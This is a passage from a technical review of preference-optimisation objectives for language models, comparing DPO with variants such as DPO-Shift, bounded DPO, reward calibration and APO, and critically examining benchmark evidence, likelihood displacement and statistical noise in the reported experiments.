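where φ is any function that always rises or always falls. If one response gains probability, the other must lose it. A policy that satisfies the constraint and has a positive margin must therefore make the preferred response more likely than under the reference policy and the dispreferred one less likely.

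Asadi and colleagues tested two choices of φ:

- **Identity.** With φ(π) = π, the pair's combined probability stays constant. The preferred response can gain at most what the dispreferred one had.
- **Logarithm.** With φ(π) = log π, the two log-ratios add up to zero. The preferred response must gain by the same factor as the dispreferred one loses.

The logarithmic constraint can conflict with the requirement that probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example, where both responses start at 0.40, the constraint can hold only until they reach 0.80 and 0.20. Making the preferred response six times as likely as the other would break it. The identity constraint allows any ratio between the two probabilities.

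In practice, Asadi and colleagues add a penalty for violations instead of enforcing the constraint, so the guarantee no longer holds. With a squared penalty, the logarithmic version is

$$L_{\mathrm{C2}} = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,(u_{+} + u_{-})^2$$

where u₊ and u₋ are the two log-ratios. The squared sum is 0.96 in state A and 10.1 in state B. The weights are

$$a = \beta\sigma(-m) - 2\lambda(u_{+} + u_{-}), \qquad b = \beta\sigma(-m) + 2\lambda(u_{+} + u_{-})$$

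The first step is the same as DPO's because both log-ratios start at 0. If both responses then become less likely, the penalty raises the weight a and lowers the weight b by the same amount. With λ = 0.0002, the value used in the experiments, log-ratios that add up to −100 change each weight by 0.04, compared with DPO's initial weight of 0.05 when β = 0.1. The experiments also included a penalty on the absolute value of the sum, which changes each weight by only λ, however far the sum falls.

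The identity version penalises the squared change in the log of the combined probability. Im and colleagues' N-DPO uses the same penalty on length-normalised probabilities. The penalty changes each response's weight in proportion to that response's share of the pair's combined probability. Long responses often differ in likelihood by many orders of magnitude, so the penalty acts almost entirely on the more likely one. If that is the dispreferred response, the penalty does little to keep the preferred one's probability from falling.

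Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare answers to 200 held-out prompts, averaging over ten seeds. The logarithmic versions did best against DPO. They also scored higher on MT-Bench than DPO, Cal-DPO, SPPO and DPO-Positive. The comparison with DPO gave a similar result for a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model. When the older GPT-J model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, the method improved on DPO at higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's outputs more random.

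They nevertheless found that raising the preferred response's probability does not always produce the best model. The best results usually came when some unseen responses gained probability. A constraint that kept all the probability within the pair would prevent this, which may explain why the looser logarithmic version worked better than the identity version.

### DPO-Shift: giving the dispreferred response less weight

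Yang and colleagues changed DPO by multiplying the dispreferred score by a factor κ between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\mathrm{Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(y^{+}) - \kappa\, s(y^{-})\big)$$

The weight b is now κ times a, so a/b is 1/κ from the first step. With κ = 0.75, the ratio is 1.33. In the example with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), where a/b must exceed 2, the preferred response gains only if κ is below 0.5. In the earlier pair with nearly identical gradients, it gains if κ is below about 0.91.

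A model can still lower this loss while the preferred response becomes less likely. With κ = 0.75, if the preferred response's probability halves, the loss stays the same when the dispreferred response's probability falls by a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of 2 under DPO.

The method trades some of the margin for a higher likelihood of the preferred response. Yang and colleagues proved that one step of their method, compared with one DPO step, changes the preferred response's average log probability by approximately 1 − κ times a weighted average of the inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩. For Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so lowering κ should usually help the preferred response. A similar calculation predicted a smaller gain in the margin for 81.7% of pairs.

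Yang and colleagues tested ten fixed values of κ and six schedules that moved κ steadily towards or away from 1. The table shows MT-Bench scores, judged by GPT-4o, after training on UltraFeedback.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| κ = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| κ = 0.75 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| κ = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| κ = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
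| κ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Seven of the 16 settings beat DPO with Llama. Three did with Qwen, and none of those three used a fixed value. Choosing the best of 16 settings on the same benchmark overstates the gain. The lowest values of κ, which protect the preferred response most, gave some of the worst scores.

At κ = 0.95, DPO-Shift had a perplexity of 4.5 on preferred test responses, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so this is a large improvement in likelihood. Response quality as scored by MT-Bench, however, was slightly lower than DPO's for Llama and the same for Qwen. In another comparison by Yang and colleagues, DPO-Shift won consistently when κ was close to 1, but the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and rewarded closeness to it.

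Moving κ slightly in the other direction was disastrous. With κ = 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

### Bounded DPO: limiting what suppression can achieve

Cho and colleagues' bounded DPO replaces the dispreferred response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its trained and reference probabilities. If μ is the trained model's share of the mixture, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{Bounded}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log t_{+} - \beta\log(\mu t_{-} + 1 - \mu)\big)$$

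The second term can add at most −β log(1 − μ) to the margin, however unlikely the dispreferred response becomes. With β = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, their recommended mixture, this is about 0.07. Any further reduction in the loss must come from raising the preferred response's probability. For a single pair, the loss is lowest only when the preferred response has a probability of 1 and the dispreferred response has a probability of 0.

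Cho and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the preferred response's probability. The expression inside σ is 0 at the start, so if the loss never rises, t₊ must stay at or above μt₋ + 1 − μ, and therefore above 1 − μ. With μ = 0.5, the preferred response keeps at least half its reference probability. In state B the loss is 0.734, higher than its starting value of 0.693, so training on this pair alone could not reach that state without the loss rising. When training on a whole dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the limit may not hold for that pair.

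The preferred weight a has the usual form, βσ(·). The dispreferred weight is

$$b = a\,\frac{\mu t_{-}}{\mu t_{-} + 1 - \mu}$$

With μ = 0.5, a is twice b at the start, and the ratio grows as the dispreferred response becomes less likely. This protects the preferred response but can weaken suppression of the dispreferred one. In the example with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the probability of the dispreferred response stops falling at two thirds of its reference value, whereas DPO would keep lowering it.

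In the dynamics experiment on 1% of UltraFeedback, bounded DPO made preferred responses more likely and dispreferred ones less likely, and stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO with a retention term did. It also scored highest in Cho and colleagues' own benchmark comparison.

| Test | DPO | Best of DPO-Positive and retention term | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.3 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
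| IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.5 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

The leads over the next best method are all under 1 point and come from single runs. Bounded DPO did better than DPO at every value of μ tested, so its advantage over DPO is less likely to be due to a lucky choice of μ.

### The incentive-score decomposition

Chen, Wu and colleagues use the same a and b to compare losses. They call these weights "incentives" and the gradients g_w and g_l "scores", which are not the scores used elsewhere here. Their table of weights includes several losses with quite different derivations:

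| Loss | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, with target margin τ | 2(τ − u₊ + u₋) | 2(τ − u₊ + u₋) |
| SimPO | βσ(·) / length of preferred response | βσ(·) / length of dispreferred response |
| DIL-BCE | σ(−u₊) | σ(u₋) |
| DDRO | 1 | t₋/(2 − t₋) |

DIL-BCE and DDRO come from methods for estimating the ratio of two probability distributions. Token-weighted losses are a partial exception to the decomposition because they keep the same form of weights but change the gradient directions.

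For a pair whose gradients have a positive cosine ρ, the preferred response does not become less likely and the dispreferred one does not become more likely if

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{a}{b} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the "disentanglement band". In the usual example, it runs from 2 to 2.5, as found earlier. A ratio below the band makes both responses less likely, and one above it makes both more likely.

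In the reported runs, DPO and IPO often fell below the band, while DIL-BCE stayed inside it on Mistral-7B. Using separate loss terms for the two responses did not always keep training inside the band, since DDRO uses them and still left it on Pythia-2.8B.

### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues' remedy, reward calibration, adjusts the weights of an existing loss during training. It aims for the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, a/b = ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, where both gradients contribute equally to the step. It multiplies a by a factor α and divides b by the same factor:

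$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|}{a/b}}$$

The method changes the gradient of the loss but not its value. To save time, it estimates gradient lengths from the model's output layer or last adapter layers, and smooths the estimates over training steps. Training Mistral-7B took about 11.4 hours instead of 11.

The adjustment can slow the growth of the margin. In the example, a DPO step with a = b = 1 changes the preferred log probability by −1 and the dispreferred one by −3, so the margin grows by 2. After calibration, the changes are about +0.16 and −0.35, so the margin grows by about 0.51.

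Chen and colleagues trained several models for one pass over UltraFeedback and averaged their benchmark scores, using four benchmarks for Pythia and six for the other models.

| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B, SimPO | 26.5 | 28.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B, DDRO | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.4 | 36.4 |
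| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DIL-BCE | 43.7 | 45.1 |

The 12-point gain from adding calibration to DPO on Mistral-7B is misleading. The model scored 36.1 before preference training, so calibration mostly prevented a failed run. After two passes over the data, plain DPO scored 36.8 and DPO with calibration scored 36.9.

The failed run scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, which is about what guessing would achieve, yet it solved 37.6% of GSM8K problems, slightly more than the original model. An uncalibrated DDRO run had exactly the same scores as the failed run on ARC and two other benchmarks. A fault in the evaluation could explain this odd pattern as well as damage from training could.

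The smaller gains on Pythia-2.8B are more plausible evidence for calibration. Calibration also improved that model's open-ended answers, with calibrated DPO winning 70.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. But uncalibrated DDRO achieved the model's highest benchmark average, even though its weights had left the band. Calibrating DDRO brought the weights closer to the middle of the band and lowered the average by 1.35 points.

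## Whether more control gave better models in the Llama-3-8B experiments

The main evidence that controllable objectives produce better models comes from the experiment D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran when they introduced APO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five objectives on each of four preference datasets, and concluded that an APO loss worked best on three of the four. This result depended on matching the APO variant to the data. APO-zero raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, while APO-down lowers both, the dispreferred one more.

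### Four datasets from the same prompts

All four datasets use the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Two are the on-policy and off-policy sets described earlier. In the other two, Llama's own answer is the dispreferred response and GPT-4-turbo supplies the preferred one.

For the CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions) dataset, GPT-4-turbo was told to edit Llama's answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. In one example, Llama had miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table as two. The revision changed the number to three and kept most of the original answer. For the Stronger Preferred dataset, GPT-4-turbo answered the prompt from scratch. Comparing the two datasets separates the effect of minimal editing from the effect of having a stronger model write the preferred response.

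| Dataset | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Token overlap | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy | better of two Llama answers | worse of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy | better of two answers by other models | worse of the two | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

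Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens that occur in both responses, divided by the number that occur in either. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded badly formatted outputs and revisions that changed the length too much, which left 32,000 pairs in the on-policy set and about 29,000 in each of the others.

### Training and results

The five objectives were DPO, KTO-pair, APO-zero, APO-down and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Each run made 18 passes over its dataset and saved a checkpoint after each one. All runs used the same learning rate, and all the preference losses used β = 0.1.

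The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, drawn from older benchmarks. GPT-3.5-turbo checks whether a model's answer matches the known one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues chose MixEval-Hard because its ranking of models closely matches that of human voters on Chatbot Arena. They used the June and August 2024 versions, which contain different questions. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version.

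The first table gives the change in points on the June version at the best of the 18 checkpoints, with the average over all 18 in brackets.

| Objective | CLAIR | On-policy | Off-policy | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.55 (−1.68) | +4.00 (+0.56) | +1.10 (−0.74) | −5.00 (−6.94) |
| KTO-pair | +2.15 (+0.79) | +2.45 (−0.51) | −1.00 (−2.89) | −1.20 (−5.21) |
| Supervised | +0.95 (−1.63) | +0.65 (−0.91) | −1.95 (−1.63) | +2.45 (+0.49) |
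| APO-zero | +7.65 (+2.93) | +4.65 (+0.02) | +0.80 (−1.99) | −1.70 (−2.72) |
| APO-down | −1.05 (−5.22) | +3.65 (+1.60) | +2.70 (+0.64) | −6.50 (−12.51) |

APO-zero on CLAIR gave the largest gain, closing 45% of the 17-point gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. With DPO on the same pairs, the best checkpoint was barely better than the original model, and checkpoints were worse on average. On Stronger Preferred, all four preference losses made the model worse at every checkpoint, and only supervised training helped.

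The second table gives the same figures for the August version.

| Objective | CLAIR | On-policy | Off-policy | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +5.05 (+2.77) | +5.20 (+2.71) | +4.30 (+2.85) | −3.10 (−4.40) |
| KTO-pair | +4.65 (+2.92) | +5.05 (+1.13) | +4.05 (+1.18) | +2.25 (+0.50) |
| Supervised | +2.70 (+0.92) | +4.20 (+2.55) | +2.85 (+0.42) | +5.05 (+2.73) |
| APO-zero | +5.95 (+4.39) | +5.35 (+2.19) | +4.65 (+1.26) | −4.85 (−12.02) |
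| APO-down | −1.20 (−3.61) | +4.25 (+3.06) | +4.80 (+3.52) | +1.65 (+0.16) |

An APO loss still leads on the same three datasets, but by much less. On CLAIR, APO-zero's lead over DPO at the best checkpoint falls from 7.10 points to 0.90, and its average lead falls from 4.61 to 1.62.

One entry in the June table must be wrong, because supervised training on off-policy data has a higher average than its best checkpoint. The same average appears for supervised training on CLAIR, so the entry is probably a copying error. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues gave different June figures for supervised training on CLAIR in their 2024 preprint, and those figures are identical to the ones for on-policy data. These errors do not affect the comparison between DPO and APO.

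### The rule for choosing a variant

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the preferred responses are better than the model's own answers, and APO-down when they are worse. Results on two of the datasets clearly support this rule. In CLAIR, the preferred responses are revisions of Llama's answers, so they should be better than the originals. APO-zero did best on this dataset on both versions of the test, at the best checkpoint and on average. In the off-policy data, about 80% of the preferred responses came from weaker models, and APO-down did best on all four measures.

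The on-policy result is ambiguous. Each preferred response is the better of two Llama answers, so it is slightly better than a typical Llama answer, and the rule therefore favours APO-zero. APO-zero had the best single checkpoint on both versions, but APO-down had the highest average on both, and even DPO's average was above APO-zero's.

The results on the Stronger Preferred dataset contradict the rule. GPT-4-turbo's answers are generally better than Llama's, yet APO-zero lowered the average score by 2.72 points in June and 12.02 in August. On the other three datasets, following the rule would have given an average gain of 1.20 points in June, compared with a loss of 0.62 for DPO. In August, the average gain would have been 3.37 points with the rule and 2.78 with DPO. When Stronger Preferred is included, DPO has the higher average in August.

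Choosing the wrong variant can be worse than having no anchor. On CLAIR, APO-down's average was 3.5 points below DPO's in June and 6.4 points below in August. On off-policy data, APO-zero's average was 1.3 and 1.6 points below DPO's. To benefit from the extra control, a trainer must therefore know how the preferred responses compare with the model's own.

### Likelihood curves

DPO's likelihood curves on held-out pairs first followed APO-zero's and later resembled APO-down's. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that this explains why DPO's benchmark results resemble APO-down's. They argue that it also explains why DPO was never the best objective, since it falls between two variants that each suit a particular kind of data.

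The June results fit this account. Across the four datasets, DPO's average changes correlate at 0.97 with APO-down's and 0.46 with APO-zero's. But in the August results, the correlations are 0.13 with APO-down and 0.98 with APO-zero. With only four datasets, a single one can determine the correlation, so the benchmark scores support the account only weakly.

Training runs with similar likelihood curves can also change a model's quality in opposite directions. With APO-zero, training on CLAIR improved the model and training on Stronger Preferred made it worse, though the curves for the two datasets looked much alike. They looked alike because in both datasets Llama's own answers start out likely and GPT-4-turbo's text starts out unlikely.

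D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a model can lower a preference loss by exploiting any difference between two responses. In a minimal revision, most differences are improvements. Two independently written answers also differ in length, layout and phrasing, and a model can widen the margin by exaggerating those features. The supervised results support this explanation, because imitating GPT-4-turbo's answers improved the model. The answers were therefore good, and the harm must have come from contrasting them with Llama's.

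### Noise and selection

The best-checkpoint figures overstate the gains, because the same benchmark was used both to choose the checkpoint and to score it. If checkpoint scores varied at random, the best of 18 would average about 1.8 standard deviations above their mean. Most of the reported standard deviations are between 1 and 2 points, so selection alone could add roughly 2 to 4 points. Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

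These standard deviations describe the spread between checkpoints of a single run, not the variation between random seeds, and each combination of dataset and objective appears to have had only one run. The finite number of questions also adds uncertainty. With the June version's 988 questions, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. APO-zero's lead of 0.65 points over DPO on on-policy data amounts to about six questions.

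Another comparison suggests that the results are sensitive to details of training. The APO-zero loss has a separate term for each response, so splitting every pair into two single examples leaves the total loss the same, apart from constants. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tested this unpaired version. On CLAIR, its best gain in June was 1.40 points, compared with 7.65 for the paired version, and its average was −1.49, compared with +2.93. On Stronger Preferred, its August average was +0.50, compared with −12.02. Splitting the pairs changes only which responses share an update, and possibly the number of updates, yet it affected the scores about as much as switching from DPO to APO-zero did.

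The shared training settings may also have favoured some losses. Eighteen passes is unusually many for DPO, whose win rate fell sharply after the first pass in the Reddit summarisation experiment described earlier. An average over 18 checkpoints therefore partly measures how well a loss holds up under overtraining. The best-checkpoint figures avoid this problem but are subject to the selection effect.

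D'Oosterlinck and colleagues took the two checkpoints from each run that scored best on MixEval-Hard and measured the average change in their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. This second benchmark provides a partial check on the selection.

| Objective | CLAIR | On-policy | Off-policy | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +2.65 | +4.98 | +2.94 | −2.89 |
| KTO-pair | +4.33 | +3.02 | −5.69 | +0.71 |
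| Supervised | −0.47 | +1.34 | −22.29 | +6.99 |
| APO-zero | +5.08 | +5.51 | −2.42 | +0.89 |
| APO-down | −6.30 | +7.63 | +2.40 | +1.87 |

APO-zero beats DPO by 2.43 points on CLAIR, which supports the original finding with less selection bias. On off-policy data, however, DPO is slightly ahead of APO-down, so the claim that DPO is never the best method holds only for MixEval-Hard. APO-down has the highest overall score with on-policy data, although the rule recommends APO-zero there.

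D'Oosterlinck and colleagues doubt the high score for supervised training on Stronger Preferred, because that model's answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. The length correction cannot reliably estimate how good a model's short answers would be when the model rarely writes any.

The scores also depend on the mix of questions in MixEval-Hard. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, supplies 267 of the 988 June questions. On these, the best CLAIR model rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, which accounts for about 4 points of its 7.65-point gain. Preference training on general instructions probably taught the model few new facts, so it may have changed how the model phrases answers or how readily it offers one. On the 231 questions from MMLU, the same model fell from 43.7% to 39.0%, and the best models from the other three datasets also lost accuracy. Only 38 questions come from the mathematics benchmarks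 GSM8K and MATH, so the experiment is a poor test of displacement on the tasks where it should do the most harm.

### Minimal revisions and displacement

CLAIR's success is in tension with the theory of displacement. The two responses in a CLAIR pair share most of their text, so the differences between them isolate what makes one better. But nearly identical pairs are also a known cause of displacement, because their gradients tend to be similar.

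The conflict may be smaller than it seems, since CLAIR pairs differ by more than a thousand character edits on average, and their token overlap is only slightly higher than that of on-policy pairs. Edit distance is also a poor predictor of displacement, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues do not report CHES scores, which predict it better.

The direction of the revision may also help. A small DPO step on a single pair lowers the preferred response's probability only if the dispreferred response has the larger gradient. In CLAIR, the preferred response starts out less likely, so it may well have the larger gradient. Early training might therefore raise its probability, until Llama's original answer becomes unlikely enough to have the larger gradient instead. This would fit the way DPO first followed APO-zero and later APO-down, but it is untested because the experiment did not measure gradients.

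If overlap causes displacement in CLAIR pairs, objectives that raise the likelihood of the preferred response should do better on them. On both versions of MixEval-Hard, APO-zero had the best average results, followed by KTO-pair, DPO and APO-down. On the August version, however, KTO-pair was only 0.15 points ahead of DPO.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* suggests that a dataset like CLAIR might instead work because its preferred responses are good. The researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on answers to UltraFeedback prompts that a reward model had graded. Better preferred responses raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap within pairs stayed about the same. Widening the gap while keeping the same preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. These figures are averages over three seeds.

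Quality alone cannot explain CLAIR's advantage over Stronger Preferred, though, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred responses in both. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied the gap in reward between the two responses, whereas D'Oosterlinck and colleagues varied how much text the responses share.

A theorem in the same work helps to interpret the Stronger Preferred result. It applies when the preferred responses are fixed and the dispreferred ones are fresh, independent samples from the model being trained. If β is small, DPO behaves approximately like supervised training on the preferred responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In an experiment of this kind, the two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2.

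Stronger Preferred nearly meets these conditions at the start of training, because Llama wrote the dispreferred answers. But those answers stayed fixed for all 18 passes while the model changed, and DPO ended up far behind supervised training. Part of the damage may therefore come from continuing to suppress answers the model no longer writes.

### Weak preferred responses without an anchor

APO-down assumes that raising the likelihood of weak preferred responses could harm a stronger model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training such a model on weak pairs with plain DPO. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

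| Model | Before | DPO | Supervised, preferred responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 59.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 64.5 | 56.1 |

Training the model to imitate the weak responses clearly made it worse, as the argument for APO-down predicts. But DPO produced small gains, even though its objective has no term that explicitly lowers the likelihood of the preferred response. An anchor may improve on those gains, but it is evidently not needed to avoid the harm.

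In a simpler experiment, Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 5.9. They then trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. The trained model averaged 81.1 headings, while supervised training on the three-heading answers lowered the average to 4.4. A model that averages 81 headings will rarely write three, so answers like the preferred ones almost certainly became less likely. DPO moved the model in the direction that separated the two responses, towards more headings, and went far past both. This can help when the direction is right, but here the model turned almost every word into a heading.

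### Replications

No one appears to have published a full replication, which would repeat the Llama-3-8B comparison with several seeds and tune each objective separately. The closest support comes from SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), its developers chose APO because it was more stable and did better in internal tests, but they gave no figures. For the model's reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B the dispreferred ones. Qwen3-32B is much larger than SmolLM3, so this is a situation in which the rule recommends APO-zero.

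Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that APO-zero improved on the supervised checkpoint by 15 to 20 points on IFEval and had the best overall results on tests outside the training domain. The IFEval gain is relative to a model with no preference training, and the playbook does not report how much of it DPO would have achieved.

A smaller comparison found no advantage for either loss. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO and with APO-zero, and obtained AlpacaEval win rates of 34.4% and 34.0%. With length control, the figures were 15.0% and 15.7%. The standard deviation was about 1.7 points, so neither difference is meaningful. Before this training, the model scored 32.9%, or 16.4% with length control, which suggests that neither loss had much effect on a model this small.

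### Choosing the anchor pair by pair

A single variant cannot suit every pair in a mixed dataset. About a fifth of the preferred responses in the off-policy data did not come from weaker models, and APO-down lowers the likelihood of these too. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues left choosing a variant for each pair to future work, and there seems to be no published test of it.

Such a test would need a reward model to rate both the preferred response and the answer that the model being trained would write to the same prompt, because the rule depends on how the two compare. These comparisons could become outdated as the model improves. A control run that assigned the variants at random, in the same proportions, would show whether matching them to individual pairs makes a difference.

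The nearest published method adjusts the loss as training progresses. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) calls it Adaptive Preference Optimization, which also shortens to APO:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{DPO}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

The weight α is small at first, so the model begins by imitating preferred code, and α grows as the preferred responses gain probability. The supervised part acts like a retention term that fades during training. In the reported runs, preferred code became more likely and dispreferred code quickly became less likely. However, the method has no setting that lowers the probability of a preferred response when it is worse than the model's own answer, as APO-down is designed to do.

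## How the comparison comes out on other tasks and models

In the Llama-3-8B experiments, APO's advantage over DPO depended on the dataset, and results elsewhere are just as uneven. On school mathematics, none of 19 alternative losses reliably beat DPO, although the test was too small to detect moderate gains. In text-to-speech, DPO did damage with some data and settings, and anchored losses avoided most of it. With better data, DPO did about as well as the anchored losses.

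### Twenty losses on school mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 other preference losses on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model generated the preference pairs itself from GSM8K training problems. Each loss was run with five random seeds, using the same data, optimiser and code throughout.

The table shows accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems for DPO and six of the other losses. The 95% intervals are calculated from the reported means and spreads, without correction for multiple tests.

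| Loss | Accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Difference from DPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | +1.3 to +6.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | +0.8 to +6.9 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16% | 1.58 | +2.40 | −0.5 to +5.3 |
| KTO | 50.48% | 2.11 | +0.71 | −2.5 to +3.9 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | | |
| APO | 48.07% | 2.73 | −1.70 | −5.4 to +2.0 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | −14.7 to −8.3 |

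With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear significant by chance even if all the losses were equally good. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, which gives 0.26%. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO by this standard, and it was worse. DPO-Positive had a p-value of 1.9%, which would have been significant in a single comparison but was not after the correction.

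Five of the six highest-scoring losses act on the preferred response on its own. ORPO and CPO include supervised training on it, DPO-Positive penalises a fall in its likelihood, and SPPO and Cal-DPO set a target for its score. The sixth, IPO, limits only the margin between the two responses. APO and KTO also treat the responses separately, but neither clearly differed from DPO.

The high scores may come more from imitation than from control over likelihoods. In a separate comparison with three seeds, supervised training on GSM8K's reference solutions scored 54.4%, higher than any of the 20 losses. This fits Pang and colleagues' results, in which supervised training alone achieved much of the gain from a retention term.

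### What the null result can bear

The results are not strong enough to support Li's conclusion that the choice of loss changes accuracy by only about one point and that developers can safely use DPO.

The main problem is that five seeds are too few. Li states that five give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but ORPO's lead of 4.12 points, about 2.5 standard deviations, was not significant. At the corrected threshold, a loss function needs a true lead of about 3.4 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detection, which is nearly 8 points with a spread like DPO's. Even a single uncorrected test would need about 4.6 points. A lead as large as APO-zero's biggest over DPO on CLAIR, 7.1 points, could easily have gone undetected here.

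Li also found that the training code ignored the seed when shuffling the data, so runs that should have differed were often identical. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Identical models should give identical answers, because the test always uses the most likely token. Yet accuracy varied between seeds for every loss function, and the paper does not explain why.

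After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO's accuracy was 49.1%, with a spread of 0.61 points, down from 2.27. IPO averaged 52.2%, and all three of its runs beat all three DPO runs. The larger spread in the main experiment may therefore have hidden some real differences between losses.

Another weakness is that Li used each method's published default settings without tuning them to this model. In the form given earlier, Cal-DPO's loss starts at about 1.2, but in these runs it ended between 10 and 45. If the code uses that form, training moved the scores away from their targets. SPPO's loss rose to 84. Both models still scored higher than DPO, so their results are weak evidence about whether the targets helped.

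The APO result is particularly hard to interpret because Li does not name the variant and lists APO under "data augmentation". On CLAIR, the average results of APO-zero and APO-down differed by about 8 points. If Li used APO-zero, it should differ little from DPO in such a short run, which made three passes over 400 small batches at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With β = 0.1, APO-zero's anchor has little effect until log-ratios approach 10. Li reports no log-ratios, so it is unclear whether the anchor took effect or whether preferred responses became less likely under any of the losses.

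### Data quality relative to the model

In text-to-speech experiments, Vu and colleagues showed how much the source of the preferred responses matters. They trained two models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, which generate sequences of tokens that other components turn into sound. The dispreferred response was the model's own speech, and the preferred response was either a human recording or the output of a stronger synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS.

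The researchers measured intelligibility by transcribing the trained models' speech with a speech recogniser and counting the wrong words. The table shows word error rates on the LibriTTS test set at β = 0.1 and, in brackets, the average change in the preferred speech's log probability per token.

| Model and preferred speech | Before | DPO | APO-zero | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.87% | 4.59% (−0.35) | 3.73% (+0.08) | 3.76% (+0.03) |
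| CosyVoice, synthetic | 3.87% | 3.27% (−0.32) | 3.32% (+0.15) | 3.62% (+0.04) |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.50% | 18.12% (−0.69) | 11.78% (+0.14) | 9.71% (+0.02) |
| GPT-SoVITS, synthetic | 9.50% | 7.54% (−0.03) | 6.73% (+0.24) | 7.20% (+0.01) |

Synthetic speech gave better results than recordings with every loss function. One reason may be that training uses an encoded version of the speech. Before encoding, both the recordings and the synthetic speech were more intelligible than CosyVoice's own speech. Encoding removed most of the recordings' advantage, but the synthetic speech kept its advantage.

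With CosyVoice, DPO lowered the likelihood of the preferred speech by almost the same amount with recordings as with synthetic speech. Errors rose with recordings but fell with synthetic speech, so the size of the displacement did not determine whether it did harm. With synthetic speech, DPO and APO-zero had nearly the same error rate, although only APO-zero made the preferred speech more likely. DPO also moved the model more than three times as far from its starting point as APO-zero did, measured by KL divergence on the expert speech. Similarity to the target speaker fell slightly, from 0.731 to 0.712 with DPO and to 0.723 with APO-zero.

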